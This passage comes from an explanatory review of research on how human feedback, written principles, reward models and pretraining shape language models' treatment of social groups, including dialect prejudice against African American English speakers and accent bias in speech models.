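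The training also changed how the models treated people in general. Zhao and colleagues gave the models 200 Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Almost nothing in the posts indicated the writers' politics. Models trained on Democrats' answers were still more affirming towards the writers than models trained on Republicans' answers, by 0.26 to 0.34 points on a five-point scale. The researchers trained each combination of model and group only once, but the gap appeared in all four models.

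A group's feedback can therefore affect everyone who uses the model, but it doesn't necessarily make the model favour that group. Neither team ran a matched-pair test, so their results don't show whether a model that had learned women's standards for toxicity would treat male and female job applicants differently.

### Countries and dialects

Post-training can also serve some people better than others when nobody deliberately selects one group's feedback. Ryan and colleagues tested this in 2024 on four chat models built from Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. The models read transcripts of a game in which one player gives hints and the other guesses a secret word, then tried to guess the word themselves. The players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English.

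The base models guessed correctly only 5% to 8% of the time, with a gap of about one percentage point between dialects. After post-training, they did better with all three dialects, but the gap grew to as much as 17.1 points. One model based on Mistral improved by 29.3 points for American English, 20.3 for Nigerian and 15.2 for Indian. The small initial gap is weak evidence that the base models understood all the players equally well, because accuracy that low leaves little room for a difference.

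Raters' preferences don't seem to be the main cause of the gap. Most of it appeared when the models were trained on example answers, before any preference data was used, and three of the four models were later trained on preferences from GPT-4 instead of people. The language of the examples may matter more. In a separate test, one model improved in most of the nine languages tested after training on examples that were 13.1% non-English, although its developers intended to build an English assistant.

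Post-training also shifted the models' answers to 245 survey questions. All the base models gave answers closer to Nigerians' than to Americans', and after post-training all of them gave answers closer to Americans'. For Llama 2, the difference went from 2.5 points in Nigeria's favour to 3.5 in America's. These are small models from 2023. Ryan and colleagues compared finished models instead of changing one part of the training at a time, so they could trace the change to post-training but not to particular examples or judgments.

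### From paid raters to written principles

A developer who wants a model to treat people equally can ask raters to favor equal treatment and hope that the model learns it from thousands of their choices. Constitutional AI instead applies the developer's written rule directly. Anthropic's principles for its earlier Claude models discouraged discrimination and drew on sources including the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

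Developers have since moved from lists of rules towards explanations. In *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic replaced its standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, but kept firm rules for some high-stakes cases. OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values in October 2026, arguing that more capable models need judgment when their instructions don't cover a case. Both changes leave it more to the model to decide what fair treatment requires in a particular case.

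A model that applies a principle is still a rater with its own leanings. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) tested what happens when models are asked to judge texts as a member of a given group would. This moved base models closer to the real judgments of every group. Models trained to follow instructions also moved closer to the judgments of white people and men, but further from those of Black people, Asian people and women, mainly on what counts as offensive. The researchers attribute this to stereotypes about what people in those groups think. If they are right, a developer can't replace the three missing immigrants in the earlier example by telling a model to imagine being one.

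#### A constitution from the public

Huang and colleagues tested what happens when the public writes the principles. They recruited 1,002 US adults, representative in age, gender, income and region, and asked them to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The participants made 1,127 proposals and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicate, nonsensical, offensive and irrelevant proposals, which left 275.

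They didn't choose among these by simple majority. A program sorted participants into two groups according to how they voted, and scored each statement by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement:

score = P(agree in group 1) × P(agree in group 2)

Suppose the groups make up 70% and 30% of participants. If 95% of the larger group and 30% of the smaller one support a statement, 75.5% of all participants support it, but its score is only 0.285. The lowest qualifying score was 0.723, so a statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85% in each.

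This protects a minority only if the program identifies it as a separate group. For example, Black immigrants might share a concern that nobody else has but be split between two groups that formed around other issues. The researchers also couldn't use the survey company's demographic data to check whether their sample was representative by race.

They then trained two models that differed only in their constitution, one with the public's principles and one with Anthropic's. On BBQ, the multiple-choice test about people in ambiguous situations, the public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions, with a comparatively large drop for disability. The public had asked for responses that are accessible and adaptable to people with disabilities, which Anthropic's list did not specifically cover. The two models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics.

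This is a much cleaner comparison than one between two companies' models, because both models had the same pretraining data, human feedback and random seed. But each constitution was used in only one training run, so the public model's nine better scores are not independent results. It's also unclear which features of the public's list helped. About half of its ideas overlapped with Anthropic's, but it put more weight on impartiality and mostly described good behaviour rather than bad. The public's model also declined more often to give opinions on political questions. Similar caution on BBQ, where the right answer to an ambiguous passage is that nobody can tell, would lower its bias score but might not change how it treats a job applicant.

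### Represent the population or follow principles?

People who favour written principles point out that anyone can read and dispute them. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that Constitutional AI's written rules are easier to debate than crowdworkers' unexplained choices. A principle can also protect people whom most raters dislike. If most people in a country look down on a minority, a representative sample of raters will pass that attitude on to the model.

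More data about the raters can't fully solve this problem. *BA-DPO* shows mathematically that the votes are the same whether a feature makes answers better or every rater is equally prejudiced in its favour. Someone has to decide which explanation to accept, and that decision is a principle even if it is unwritten.

The case for representation starts with who writes the principles that a model is trained to follow. Ali and colleagues argue that Constitutional AI bypasses disagreement by fixing norms in advance, which risks imposing a narrow set of values. Asking the public helps, but *Alignment as Jurisprudence* notes that this also involves a kind of majority rule. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of methods for handling diverse values, points out that none of these methods can correct unrepresentative feedback or recover an option that raters were never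 offered.

Firm rules and larger panels of raters are suited to different questions. A bank's model shouldn't charge Amina more than Anna for the same loan, however raters vote, so a firm rule against it makes more sense than a larger panel. It is harder to settle by rule whether a joke demeans immigrants, because a principle requiring the model to be respectful doesn't specify what immigrants find disrespectful. The three raters who objected probably know more about that than the seven who didn't.

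## How do reward models score words for groups of people?

Raters judge a limited number of answers, but the reward model trained on their choices can score any text. Researchers can therefore submit a group's name as an answer and read its score, without the refusals that make chatbots hard to question.

### Every token as an answer

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested ten open reward models, nine of them from the top 20 of RewardBench, a public leaderboard. Four of the ten are based on Google's Gemma 2 and six on Meta's Llama 3 family. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contain about 128,000 tokens for the Llama-based models and 256,000 for the Gemma-based ones.

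Words such as "love" and "freedom" scored highest, but the lowest-scoring tokens were more varied. In the smallest Gemma-based model, scores ran from about −9.6 to 4.6, and the lowest-scoring words included slurs, "Hitler" and "murderers". They also included "blacks", at −9.25. "Pathologist" had the same score, so a word can score this low without being an insult or referring to a crime. In a small Llama-based model from the same developer, most of the lowest-scoring tokens were fragments of computer code, but "homosexuals" scored −11.31, below "jihadists" at −11.06.

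To compare the models with people, the researchers used EloEverything, a website that shows visitors two items from Wikipedia and asks which they rank higher. Its 12,515 users had made 1.8 million comparisons among about 7,500 items. The researchers had the reward models score the same items as answers to "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?" In the table, 1 is the highest rank.

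| Item | Users' rank | Models' average rank |
|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Human sexual activity | 45 | 5,913 |
| Electronics | 78 | 3,966 |
| Black people | 203 | 6,591 |

The users were volunteers who don't represent any particular population, so a reward model needn't match their ranking. The models also ranked many harmless things far lower than the users did. "Electronics" fell almost 3,900 places, perhaps because the models favoured words for feelings, such as "hope" and "happiness". But "Black people" fell much further, to below roughly seven in eight of the items.

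### Avoidance or low regard?

Christian and colleagues suggest that the low scores are a side effect of training models to be harmless. If words for minorities appear mostly in answers that raters rejected as unsafe, a reward model may learn to give the words themselves low scores. Some hate-speech detectors have similarly flagged harmless sentences that contained "Muslim" or "mosque". The researchers didn't check how often such words appear in rejected answers, so this explanation is a hypothesis.

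A reward model that has learned to avoid mentioning a group should give the group's name a low score whatever the question. If the model has instead learned a negative association with the group, the name should score low as an answer to what the greatest thing ever is, and high as an answer to what the worst thing is.

For the smallest Gemma-based model, the researchers searched for two-token answers with very low scores and found "Jews" next to a fragment of code for both questions. The answer scored −11.2 on the "greatest" question and −11.9 on the "worst" question. They also added up each single token's scores for "best" and "worst". Among the tokens that the Gemma and Llama vocabularies share, "Jews" had the lowest total. Of the 20 lowest, 14 were ordinary words for ethnic, national, religious or sexual groups. These included "Blacks" and "gays" but also "Germans" and "Whites", and contempt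 for minorities would not explain why "Whites" is on the list.

The low totals for groups seem to come from reward training and not just from group names being poor answers to both questions. Poor fit may be part of the explanation, since many irrelevant tokens, such as bits of code, also had low totals. But when the researchers did the same sum with the probabilities from ordinary Gemma language models, neither groups nor taboo words were concentrated among the lowest totals.

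This pattern doesn't appear in every model. The small Llama-based model had "Jews", "Muslims", "Mexicans", "Republicans" and "lesbians" among its 20 lowest totals, but a larger Llama-based model from the same developer had no such groups among its 20 lowest.

Tests with whole sentences also suggest that reward models penalise stereotypes about some subjects more than others. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) evaluated 27 reward models, five of them in depth. They used StereoSet to compare a stereotyped continuation of a sentence with one that contradicts the stereotype. Leading models scored the contradicting continuation higher for race and religion, but the stereotyped one higher for gender and occupation. Averaging the four categories can make such a model look neutral. Safety training that concentrates on racial and religious abuse could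 produce this split, although the study didn't trace it to any training data.

StereoSet also includes irrelevant continuations. Four of the five models chose a coherent stereotype over irrelevant text in 87% to 95% of pairs. The fifth did so less often, so it sometimes avoided a stereotype by rewarding a reply that made no sense. RewardBench scores don't reliably predict how a model treats stereotypes. Across 24 models, those with higher scores tended to avoid racial stereotypes more (a correlation of 0.56) but, if anything, gender stereotypes less (−0.37).

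Avoidance can also be harmful. A language model trained on such scores might leave a group out of answers where it belongs, which Christian and colleagues call "linguistic erasure". But a one-word answer to a strange question is very different from the conversations that reward models normally score, and the wording of a prompt can change results substantially. In one of Ghazaryan and Dönmez's tests of moral judgment, a model's accuracy rose from 39.4% to 99.6% when the prompt made the task explicit.

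### How a score changes what a model writes

A reward model affects users only through the language model it helps to train. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the formula for what this training aims at:

π_new(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · exp(β r(x, y))

Here π_base(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y to prompt x, r(x, y) is the reward, and π_new(y | x) is the probability after training. The symbol ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1. This is another form of the earlier odds formula for DPO, except that β now multiplies the reward instead of dividing it, so a larger β means a weaker penalty for differing from the starting model.

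Suppose a model writes stories about surgeons and makes the surgeon a man with probability 0.6 and a woman with probability 0.4. If the reward model scores both versions equally, training multiplies both probabilities by the same number and the split stays at 60 to 40. An even-handed reward model therefore doesn't remove a bias that the starting model already has. To reach an even split, the reward has to favour the stories about women by enough to cancel the original odds of 1.5:

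exp(β Δr) = 0.6 / 0.4, so β Δr = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41

where Δr is the difference in reward between the two versions. If β is 10, a difference of just 0.04 is enough.

Real training only approximates this result, so biased scores may not reach a model's output in practice. Among these studies, the clearest evidence that they do comes from images. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) used reward models meant to measure picture quality to adjust the random noise from which an image generator starts. The prompts for this test didn't mention race or gender. With two of the reward models, HPS and ImageReward, more than 80% of the images that had shown Black people showed white people after the adjustment, according to an automatic classifier. With ImageReward, over 39% of the images that had shown women were then classified as showing men.

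This method adjusts each picture directly to raise its score, without changing the generator's parameters, so the percentages are a poor guide to what happens when a reward model is used to train a chatbot. But they show that raising a "quality" score can change who appears in the pictures.

### Values inherited from the base model

A reward model starts out as a language model, so pretraining could influence its scores as well as the model later trained with those scores. The first hint came from a Gemma-based and a Llama-based reward model that one developer had trained on the same preference data. As the greatest thing ever, the Gemma version ranked "love" first, while the Llama version ranked "freedom" first.

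Christian and colleagues studied this difference using psychologists' word lists for two kinds of value. Agency covers individual goals, with words such as "success" and "ability", while communion covers relationships, with words such as "family" and "friendship". They put 54 versions of the question to the same ten reward models. When asked for something good, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. When asked for something bad, the pattern reversed. The ordinary Llama and Gemma language models showed the same difference in their word probabilities, even before post-training.

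These models differed in many ways besides their origins, so the researchers trained their own reward models. They started from post-trained versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and used the same preference data and training settings for both. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed over roughly the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. Only the starting model differed, so it caused the remaining gap. The experiment can't show which pretraining documents were responsible, or whether the pretraining text mattered more than other differences between the two starting models.

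More feedback reduced the inherited difference. In runs using between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from another dataset, the Llama-based and Gemma-based models came close together only at about 100,000. A Qwen-based reward model leaned towards communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and it still differed from the other two after training on the most comparisons tested. The inherited difference also remained in a pair of reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. However, their training method deliberately preserved some of the original model's abilities, and may have preserved its values too.

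These experiments compared words for agency and communion, and none measured how a reward model scores one group of people against another. However, writers of recommendation letters have tended to describe women in more communal and less agentic terms than men, so a reward model that favours agency words could score a letter lower if it is written in the style often used for women. Nobody appears to have tested whether the inherited differences have this effect.

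Pretraining could also affect groups more directly, through how common their names are. In their earlier study, Christian and colleagues found that most of the ten reward models gave higher scores to words that are more common in English. This was partly because positive words are more common, but in some models the link remained after the researchers allowed for that. A reward model might therefore give a group's name a lower score just because it rarely appears in print.

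### Adding "I am a woman" to an answer

The inherited differences show that feedback doesn't always override the base model, but in another experiment it seems to have done so almost completely. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on public preference data and added short statements such as "I am a woman." or "I am black." to the start of the answers. The rest of each answer stayed the same, so any change in score came from the added words.

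One set of training data came from Reddit's legal advice forum, and answers with more upvotes were treated as better. A reward model built from Llama 2 7B and trained on these data scored an answer containing "I am a woman." higher than the same answer without it 98.8% of the time. It scored "I am a woman." higher than "I am a man." about 90% of the time, and "I am black." higher than "I am white." about 79% of the time.

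The added words could also outweigh the quality of the advice. Without them, the model's scores matched Reddit users' choice of the better answer 79% of the time. When the researchers added "I am a woman." only to the worse answer, the match rate fell by 18 percentage points. On a human resources forum, adding "I am a man." to the better answer and "I am a woman." to the worse one lowered the rate to 47%, slightly below chance.

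Because these statements describe the person giving the advice, not the person asking for it, the result doesn't show that the model would serve women better. Reddit users may upvote answers that draw on personal experience, and a reward model could learn to favour anything that sounds like a personal introduction. That would explain why answers without an introduction scored worst, but not why scores differed between introductions.

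Which statements scored highest depended on the training data. Reward models trained on Anthropic's public preference data, in which language models had written the answers, gave the highest scores to answers with no statement about gender. The results for race were noisier, but "I am white" tended to score higher than "I am black", the reverse of the pattern with Reddit data.

Kumar, He and colleagues also tested the base models before reward training by asking them directly which answer was better. The models' preferences differed. Flan-T5-Large, for instance, preferred "I am white." to "I am hispanic.", while Falcon-7B preferred the reverse. After training on Reddit data, the models largely converged on the same preferences. This suggests that those preferences came mainly from the preference data, although the researchers measured the models differently before and after training.

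A base model's leanings may last longest on questions that the preference data hardly cover, which would explain why this result seems to contradict the finding that base models have a lasting influence. The amount of feedback can't explain the difference, since each Reddit dataset contained only around 10,000 examples. The subject of the feedback is a more likely reason, because advice threads probably contain many clues about how readers respond to people who introduce themselves, but few about whether love is greater than freedom.

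#### A fix in the data

The researchers then tried to remove the effect by changing the training data. They made three extra versions of each comparison, putting randomly chosen statements in front of the two answers and keeping the original verdict. A statement such as "I am a woman" then appeared about as often on the losing answer as on the winning one, so it no longer helped predict the verdict.

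After this training, an added statement was much less likely to change which answer the reward models scored higher, and the models matched the original human choices about as often as before. They now favoured answers without a statement, but differences between genders and between races were mostly close to zero. Training with statements about race also reduced the effect of statements about gender, though less than training with statements about gender did.

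The researchers edited the data and retrained, so this is good evidence that the data can remove the bias as well as create it. But the test used the same kind of blunt statement as the training. A reward model could pass it and still score text differently because of a name or the way someone writes. Some reward models, for example, penalise African American English.

### Whose opinions score highest

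A reward model can also favour a group by giving higher scores to the opinions its members hold. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared the scores of seven open reward models with Americans' answers to 493 survey questions on subjects such as science, politics and relationships. Elle used each model to score every possible answer to each question, converted the scores into percentages, and measured how closely these matched the answers of 60 groups of respondents.

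How well a reward model matched people overall depended mostly on the model. On a second dataset, which covered people from many countries, the match with all respondents together ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect. The ranking of American groups by how well they were matched varied less between models, with an average correlation of 0.67 between any two models' rankings. The models tended to match people from the South and people with less formal education best, and people with strong political ideologies and some religious groups worst.

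The conversion of scores into percentages may explain part of this result, which is surprising if one expects a reward model to reflect the views of the people who write preference data. If a model gives two answers scores that differ by 0.1, the conversion gives them about 52 and 48 percent. A difference of 3 gives 95 and 5 percent. Only the order of the scores decides which answer wins, but a model with a narrow range of scores will look like a group whose members are evenly divided. People with strong ideologies tend to agree with one another, so such a model would match them badly whichever answers it favoured. Elle gathered most of the data in 2024, and newer reward models may behave differently.

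Telling reward models whose opinions to reflect didn't help much. Elle tried three ways of adding a person's group to the prompt, and in most cases the models matched that group's answers better with the original prompt. Developers who want a reward model to represent a group will probably have to change its training data.

The seven models differed more on stereotypes. On BBQ, the test about people in ambiguous situations, one model chose "unknown" far too often and another never chose it. All seven did worse on questions about disabled people than on questions about some other groups, such as women.

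#### Scores for different questions

Some researchers compare the average scores that groups receive when their members ask about different things. Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, compared academic fields rather than races or genders. They collected 2,000 paper titles and abstracts from each of eight fields, including physics and economics, and used eight reward models to score each abstract as an answer to a request to write it. The researchers argue that a fair model should give every field the same average score because experts wrote all the abstracts.

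Every reward model gave significantly different average scores to the two fields in at least 23 of the 28 possible pairs, and most of the models gave higher scores to similar fields. Song and colleagues conclude that better reward models are also fairer, because the top two on RewardBench had the smallest gaps as a percentage of the average score, at 12% and 10%. The largest gap was 263%.

These percentages aren't a sound basis for that conclusion because only the differences between a reward model's scores have meaning. Adding 10 to every score would change nothing in training but could make the percentages much smaller. One model had a gap of −112% because its average score was below zero. On another measure, which compares the gaps between fields with the variation within each field, the top model on RewardBench ranked second worst.

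A lower average for one field may also do no harm. If a reward model takes two points off every answer to a question about economics, the reweighting formula gives the same result as before, because the differences between the answers' scores don't change. Economists would be worse off only if the reward model were worse at telling good economics answers from bad ones. Testing that would require at least two answers of different quality to each question, but the benchmark has only one.

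## Why do models judge speakers of some dialects more harshly?

A model can judge speakers of a dialect more harshly because it misinterprets what they write or because it rates them lower for writing that way. In African American English (AAE), "I be working late" means that the writer often works late. Suppose a letting agency's model processes a message from a prospective tenant that contains this sentence. If the model interprets it to mean that the tenant is working late tonight, it has misinterpreted the dialect. If it interprets the sentence correctly and still rates the tenant as less reliable than someone who wrote "I often work late", it is marking the tenant down for the dialect. Better comprehension would fix the first problem but might not fix the second. Many studies of dialect bias measure only one of them.

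### The same message in two dialects

Sociolinguists have measured attitudes toward dialects since the 1960s by playing people recordings of the same words in different accents and asking them to judge the speakers. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) adapts this method, called the matched-guise technique, for language models. The researchers first released the study as *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*.

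Hofmann and colleagues took 2,019 tweets in African American English (AAE), each with a translation into standard American English. For example, a tweet that began "I be so happy when I wake up" had a translation that began "I am so happy". They put each version into a sentence such as "A person who says this tends to be" and recorded the probability that a model gave to possible next words. If "lazy" had a probability of 0.3% after the AAE version and 0.2% after the translation, the model would associate laziness more with AAE. The prompts never mentioned race. The researchers also compared unrelated tweets in the two varieties and got similar results.

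Researchers tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, with adjectives from studies that had recorded Americans' stereotypes about African Americans since 1933. The words GPT-4 associated most strongly with African American English were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the researchers asked about African Americans by name, GPT-4's top words were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". The models' covert stereotypes, which dialect alone brought out, were on average more negative than any the human studies had recorded.

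Dialect also changed the models' decisions. When matching people to jobs, the models linked AAE least with work such as psychologist, professor and economist, and most with work such as cook, soldier and guard. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, they convicted 68.7% of the time when the tweet was in AAE and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For defendants guilty of first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time for AAE and 22.8% for standard English. These rates can't predict what would happen in a real court, because the models convicted most defendants based on a tweet alone. The gaps still show that dialect can push a decision about someone in a harmful direction.

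One objection is that a tweet and its translation may differ in formality as well as dialect, and people judge informal writing differently too. Hofmann and colleagues therefore tested individual features of AAE, such as "ain't" and the use of "finna" for something about to happen. All eight features brought out the stereotypes, and texts with more of these features did so more strongly. They also report that neither a general bias against dialects nor a bias against any departure from standard English adequately explained the results.

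#### What human feedback changed

Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, trained without human feedback, with GPT-3.5, trained with it, to see whether the feedback helped. The table shows how favourable each model's strongest associations were, from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| What the prompt contained | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| African Americans, by name | −0.22 | 1.05 |
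| Text in AAE | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The improvement in the first row is large, but the change in the second could easily be chance. The gap between what the models said about African Americans and how they judged AAE speakers therefore widened, even though the covert stereotypes didn't clearly get worse. GPT-3.5 is a later commercial model and may differ from GPT-3 in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the feedback. The comparison also used too few measurements to rule out a modest covert improvement.

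### Newer models and other languages

The models in that study are now old, but later tests have found similar patterns. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) reports that nearly all the models tested linked dialect with nearly all the stereotyped traits examined. On a scale where 0 means no bias, GPT-5 Mini scored 1.0 for associating text in dialect with "uneducated", and 0.91 when it had to make a decision related to that trait. German dialects don't mark their speakers as members of a racial minority, so a model can be biased against a dialect without any racial stereotype.

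The AAE results are harder to interpret because AAE differs from standard American English both in who speaks it and in its prestige. A study at Dalhousie University in Canada tried to separate these factors by adding two varieties from Nigeria, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. Models that reacted only to race should mark down both Nigerian varieties along with AAE, while models that reacted only to prestige should rate Nigerian Standard English above Pidgin. Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) describes how ten open models judged the writers of 260 sets of sentences as possible tenants, neighbours and roommates. The models associated different varieties with different stereotypes, which a simple split between standard and non-standard English would not capture.

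Employers and landlords often compare people instead of judging them one at a time. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets to test whether comparison affects bias. Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4 rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, including intelligence, laziness and politeness. The models gave the AAE versions worse ratings, and the gap grew when the prompt included both versions. A screening program that ranks applicants could therefore be more biased than a test with one applicant at a time would suggest.

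The gap grew again when the prompt named the dialect. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contrary to Hofmann and colleagues' finding that models show less prejudice when a prompt is explicit, but Hofmann and colleagues' prompts named African Americans, while Kondapally and colleagues' named a way of writing. The German study also found more bias when it named a dialect than when it used one. Developers may have trained models to speak well of racial groups without doing the same for dialects.

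These ratings are weaker evidence of low regard for people than they appear, because the models rated the content of the tweets, not their authors. A model could reasonably rate a casual tweet as less "sophisticated" than a tidy rewrite, but a lower score for intelligence is much harder to defend when both versions mean the same thing.

Kondapally and colleagues then trained Llama to give both versions of a tweet the score it had originally given the standard version. This reduced the bias on five traits, including intelligence and politeness, when the model rated one tweet at a time. The improvement didn't hold consistently when it was given the two versions together.

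A model can strongly associate a dialect with a group without being prejudiced against that group. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) tested whether models associate Straattaal, a variety of Dutch, with names common among people from migrant backgrounds. On a scale with a maximum of 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.87 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.80, while Qwen3-30B showed little association. A model with accurate information about who tends to speak Straattaal would score high even if it had no bias against them. But that information also makes prejudice possible, because a model can apply a stereotype about a dialect's speakers only if it can link the dialect to them.

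#### Accents

Models that take speech as input can also react to an accent, which a written transcript doesn't show. *VIBE* (2026) tested this with open-ended tasks and found that a speaker's accent changed the answers most when people asked for advice and least when the model reviewed job candidates. In a check with recordings of 24 speakers, the average shift was about four times as large for advice as for job candidate reviews, so a test that covered only hiring would have missed most of the effect.

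*The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) compared the quality of spoken advice across accents. The answers were equally respectful in 88% of comparisons, but their helpfulness varied. LFM2-Audio gave its most helpful answers to speakers with a southern British accent and its least helpful to those with an eastern European one, a difference of 0.59 points. For Qwen3-Omni, the widest gap was 0.14 points. When a language model instead picked the best and worst answers from small groups, no accent differed significantly from mainstream American English, so the effect on helpfulness may not be robust.

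A model that misunderstands a speaker could give less helpful answers without judging the speaker harshly. *Investigating Accent Bias in AI Intelligibility of L2 English Accents* (2026) found that Siri and Google Assistant transcribed English less accurately for people with some first languages than for others. Five human experts who transcribed some of the same recordings showed no such bias, which suggests that the speech was clear enough to understand.

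### How well do models understand AAE?

A maths problem has the same answer whoever asks it, so a model's accuracy on such problems can show whether it understands a dialect, separately from how it judges the speaker. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.5, on 1,200 problems in mathematics, programming, logic and planning, each written in both African American English (AAE) and standard English. All eight did worse overall in AAE.

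| Model, reasoning before it answered | Standard English | AAE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1% | 88.0% |
| Llama 70B | 73.7% | 69.3% |
| Llama 8B | 55.9% | 50.2% |
| Qwen 8B | 81.1% | 79.6% |

Letting the models reason first narrowed the gap in four of them and widened it in the other four. There were also exceptions to the average pattern, such as Qwen 8B's planning score, which was almost six points higher in AAE.

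Translation into a dialect might change what a text means, so Yang checked for this on two other collections of paired texts. A program that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers gave AAE tweets and their translations an average similarity of 0.92, compared with 0.41 for unrelated texts. For sentences converted into five dialects by a set of rules, the similarity was above 0.98. These results rule out large changes in meaning, but a logic puzzle can depend on a single small word, and a measure of overall similarity could miss a change to it.

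#### Is the tokenizer to blame?

Before a model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into pieces called tokens. The tokenizer's list of possible tokens is built from common text, so it may keep "building" whole but split "buildin'" into three tokens. Yang found that all seven tokenizers tested used more tokens per word for African American English (AAE) than for standard English, by an average of 0.07. Text split into more fragments could be harder for a model to process.

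To test this, Yang gave nine models the same problems split into single characters, so that both dialects were split the same way. If the usual splitting caused the gap in accuracy, the gap should have shrunk, but it narrowed in four models and widened in five. The models also still represented the two dialects differently. Given a model's internal state just before it answered, a simple classifier could identify the question's dialect at least 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

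So the way a tokenizer splits a question can't be the only cause. But the models had learned from text split in the usual way, and the experiment couldn't undo any effect this had during training. Testing for such an effect would require a model trained on single characters from the start.

#### What a model would learn from each version

Yang then looked at pretraining by calculating how training on each text would change a base model's parameters. If a model learned content independently of dialect, the AAE and standard versions of a problem should change its parameters in similar directions. A similarity of 1 means the directions are identical.

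In nine base models, the average similarity between a problem in standard English and the same problem rewritten in African American English was only 0.35, compared with 0.57 between two different problems in standard English. Deleting 15% of the characters in a standard-English problem had about the same effect, with a similarity of 0.36 to the original.

Yang's striking result doesn't quite support the conclusion that AAE content is harder for models to learn from than unrelated content in standard English. Pretraining teaches a model to predict exact words, so different words will change its parameters in different directions even when the meaning is the same. The unrelated problems also came from the same benchmark and probably shared many phrases. And the direction of a change doesn't show how much the model would learn from it.

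Yang also found that randomly changing characters or translating text into other languages lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 percentage points, while AAE lowered it by 3.1. Deleting letters changed the training signal about as much as AAE did but lowered accuracy much less. A model's difficulty with AAE must therefore involve more than unfamiliar spelling, and the similarity scores are a poor guide to that difficulty.

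AAE was harder for the models to predict. The average penalty per token, measured with natural logarithms, was 0.56 higher than for standard English, so a typical AAE token got only about 57% of the probability of a standard English one. We would expect this if the models had seen little of the dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites estimates by Deas and colleagues that AAE makes up at most 0.18% of documents in major pretraining corpora.

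#### Understanding without respect

Misunderstanding AAE is probably not the main reason models judge its speakers harshly. Hofmann and colleagues found that larger models predicted AAE text better than smaller ones did but showed more covert prejudice against its speakers, even though their overt prejudice against African Americans was lower. If misunderstanding were the main cause, models that understood AAE better should have judged its speakers more kindly. This comparison doesn't prove that understanding a dialect creates prejudice against it.

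Hofmann and colleagues suspect that the bias comes from the training text. The web contains parodies of African American English (AAE), known as "Mock Ebonics", and a model could learn from them to associate the dialect with stupidity or laziness. Developers filter out much openly racist writing and train models not to produce it, but a parody may contain no slurs for a filter to catch. This would explain why a model describes African Americans favorably when a prompt names the group, but describes people who write in AAE unfavorably.

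If they are right, adding more AAE to a corpus could help models understand the dialect without improving how they judge its speakers, and could even make those judgments harsher if the new text included a lot of parody. Neither Hofmann and colleagues nor Yang tested this by training a model on altered text. Researchers could test it with little compute by training one copy of a small model, like those Trhlik and colleagues used, on ordinary writing by AAE speakers and another copy on the same amount of parody. If parody is the cause, the second copy should judge AAE speakers more harshly even if both copies understand the dialect equally well.

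### Raters and reward models

Human feedback could add further prejudice. A 2019 study by Sap and colleagues found that AAE tweets were more likely than others to be labelled offensive, as Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) recount in *Rejected Dialects*. Misunderstanding could explain some of these labels, since a rater who doesn't speak AAE may mistake a friendly phrase for an insult. Raters' attitudes probably matter too, since later work by Sap and colleagues found that raters with more racist beliefs were more likely to call AAE toxic. If either misunderstanding or racist attitudes affect preference data, a reward model could learn to penalise the dialect.

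Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models on RewardBench, where each example has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. They removed the programming questions and used grammar and spelling rules to convert the remaining 1,843 examples into African American English (AAE). All 17 reward models picked the better answer less often when the examples were in AAE, by an average of four percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them.

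This is mainly evidence about comprehension, because the two answers in each pair were in the same dialect and a general bias against AAE would have lowered both scores. The mistakes can still be serious. When a user asked for their partner's iPhone PIN, one reward model correctly scored a refusal higher in standard English but scored an answer that revealed the PIN higher when the same exchange was in AAE.

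Mire and colleagues also compared the scores that reward models gave the same answer in each dialect. This comes closer to measuring regard, though for a way of writing rather than a person. On the converted examples, every model favoured standard English, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. But on 2,365 pairs of human-written texts, six models favoured standard English, nine favoured African American English (AAE) and two showed no clear preference.

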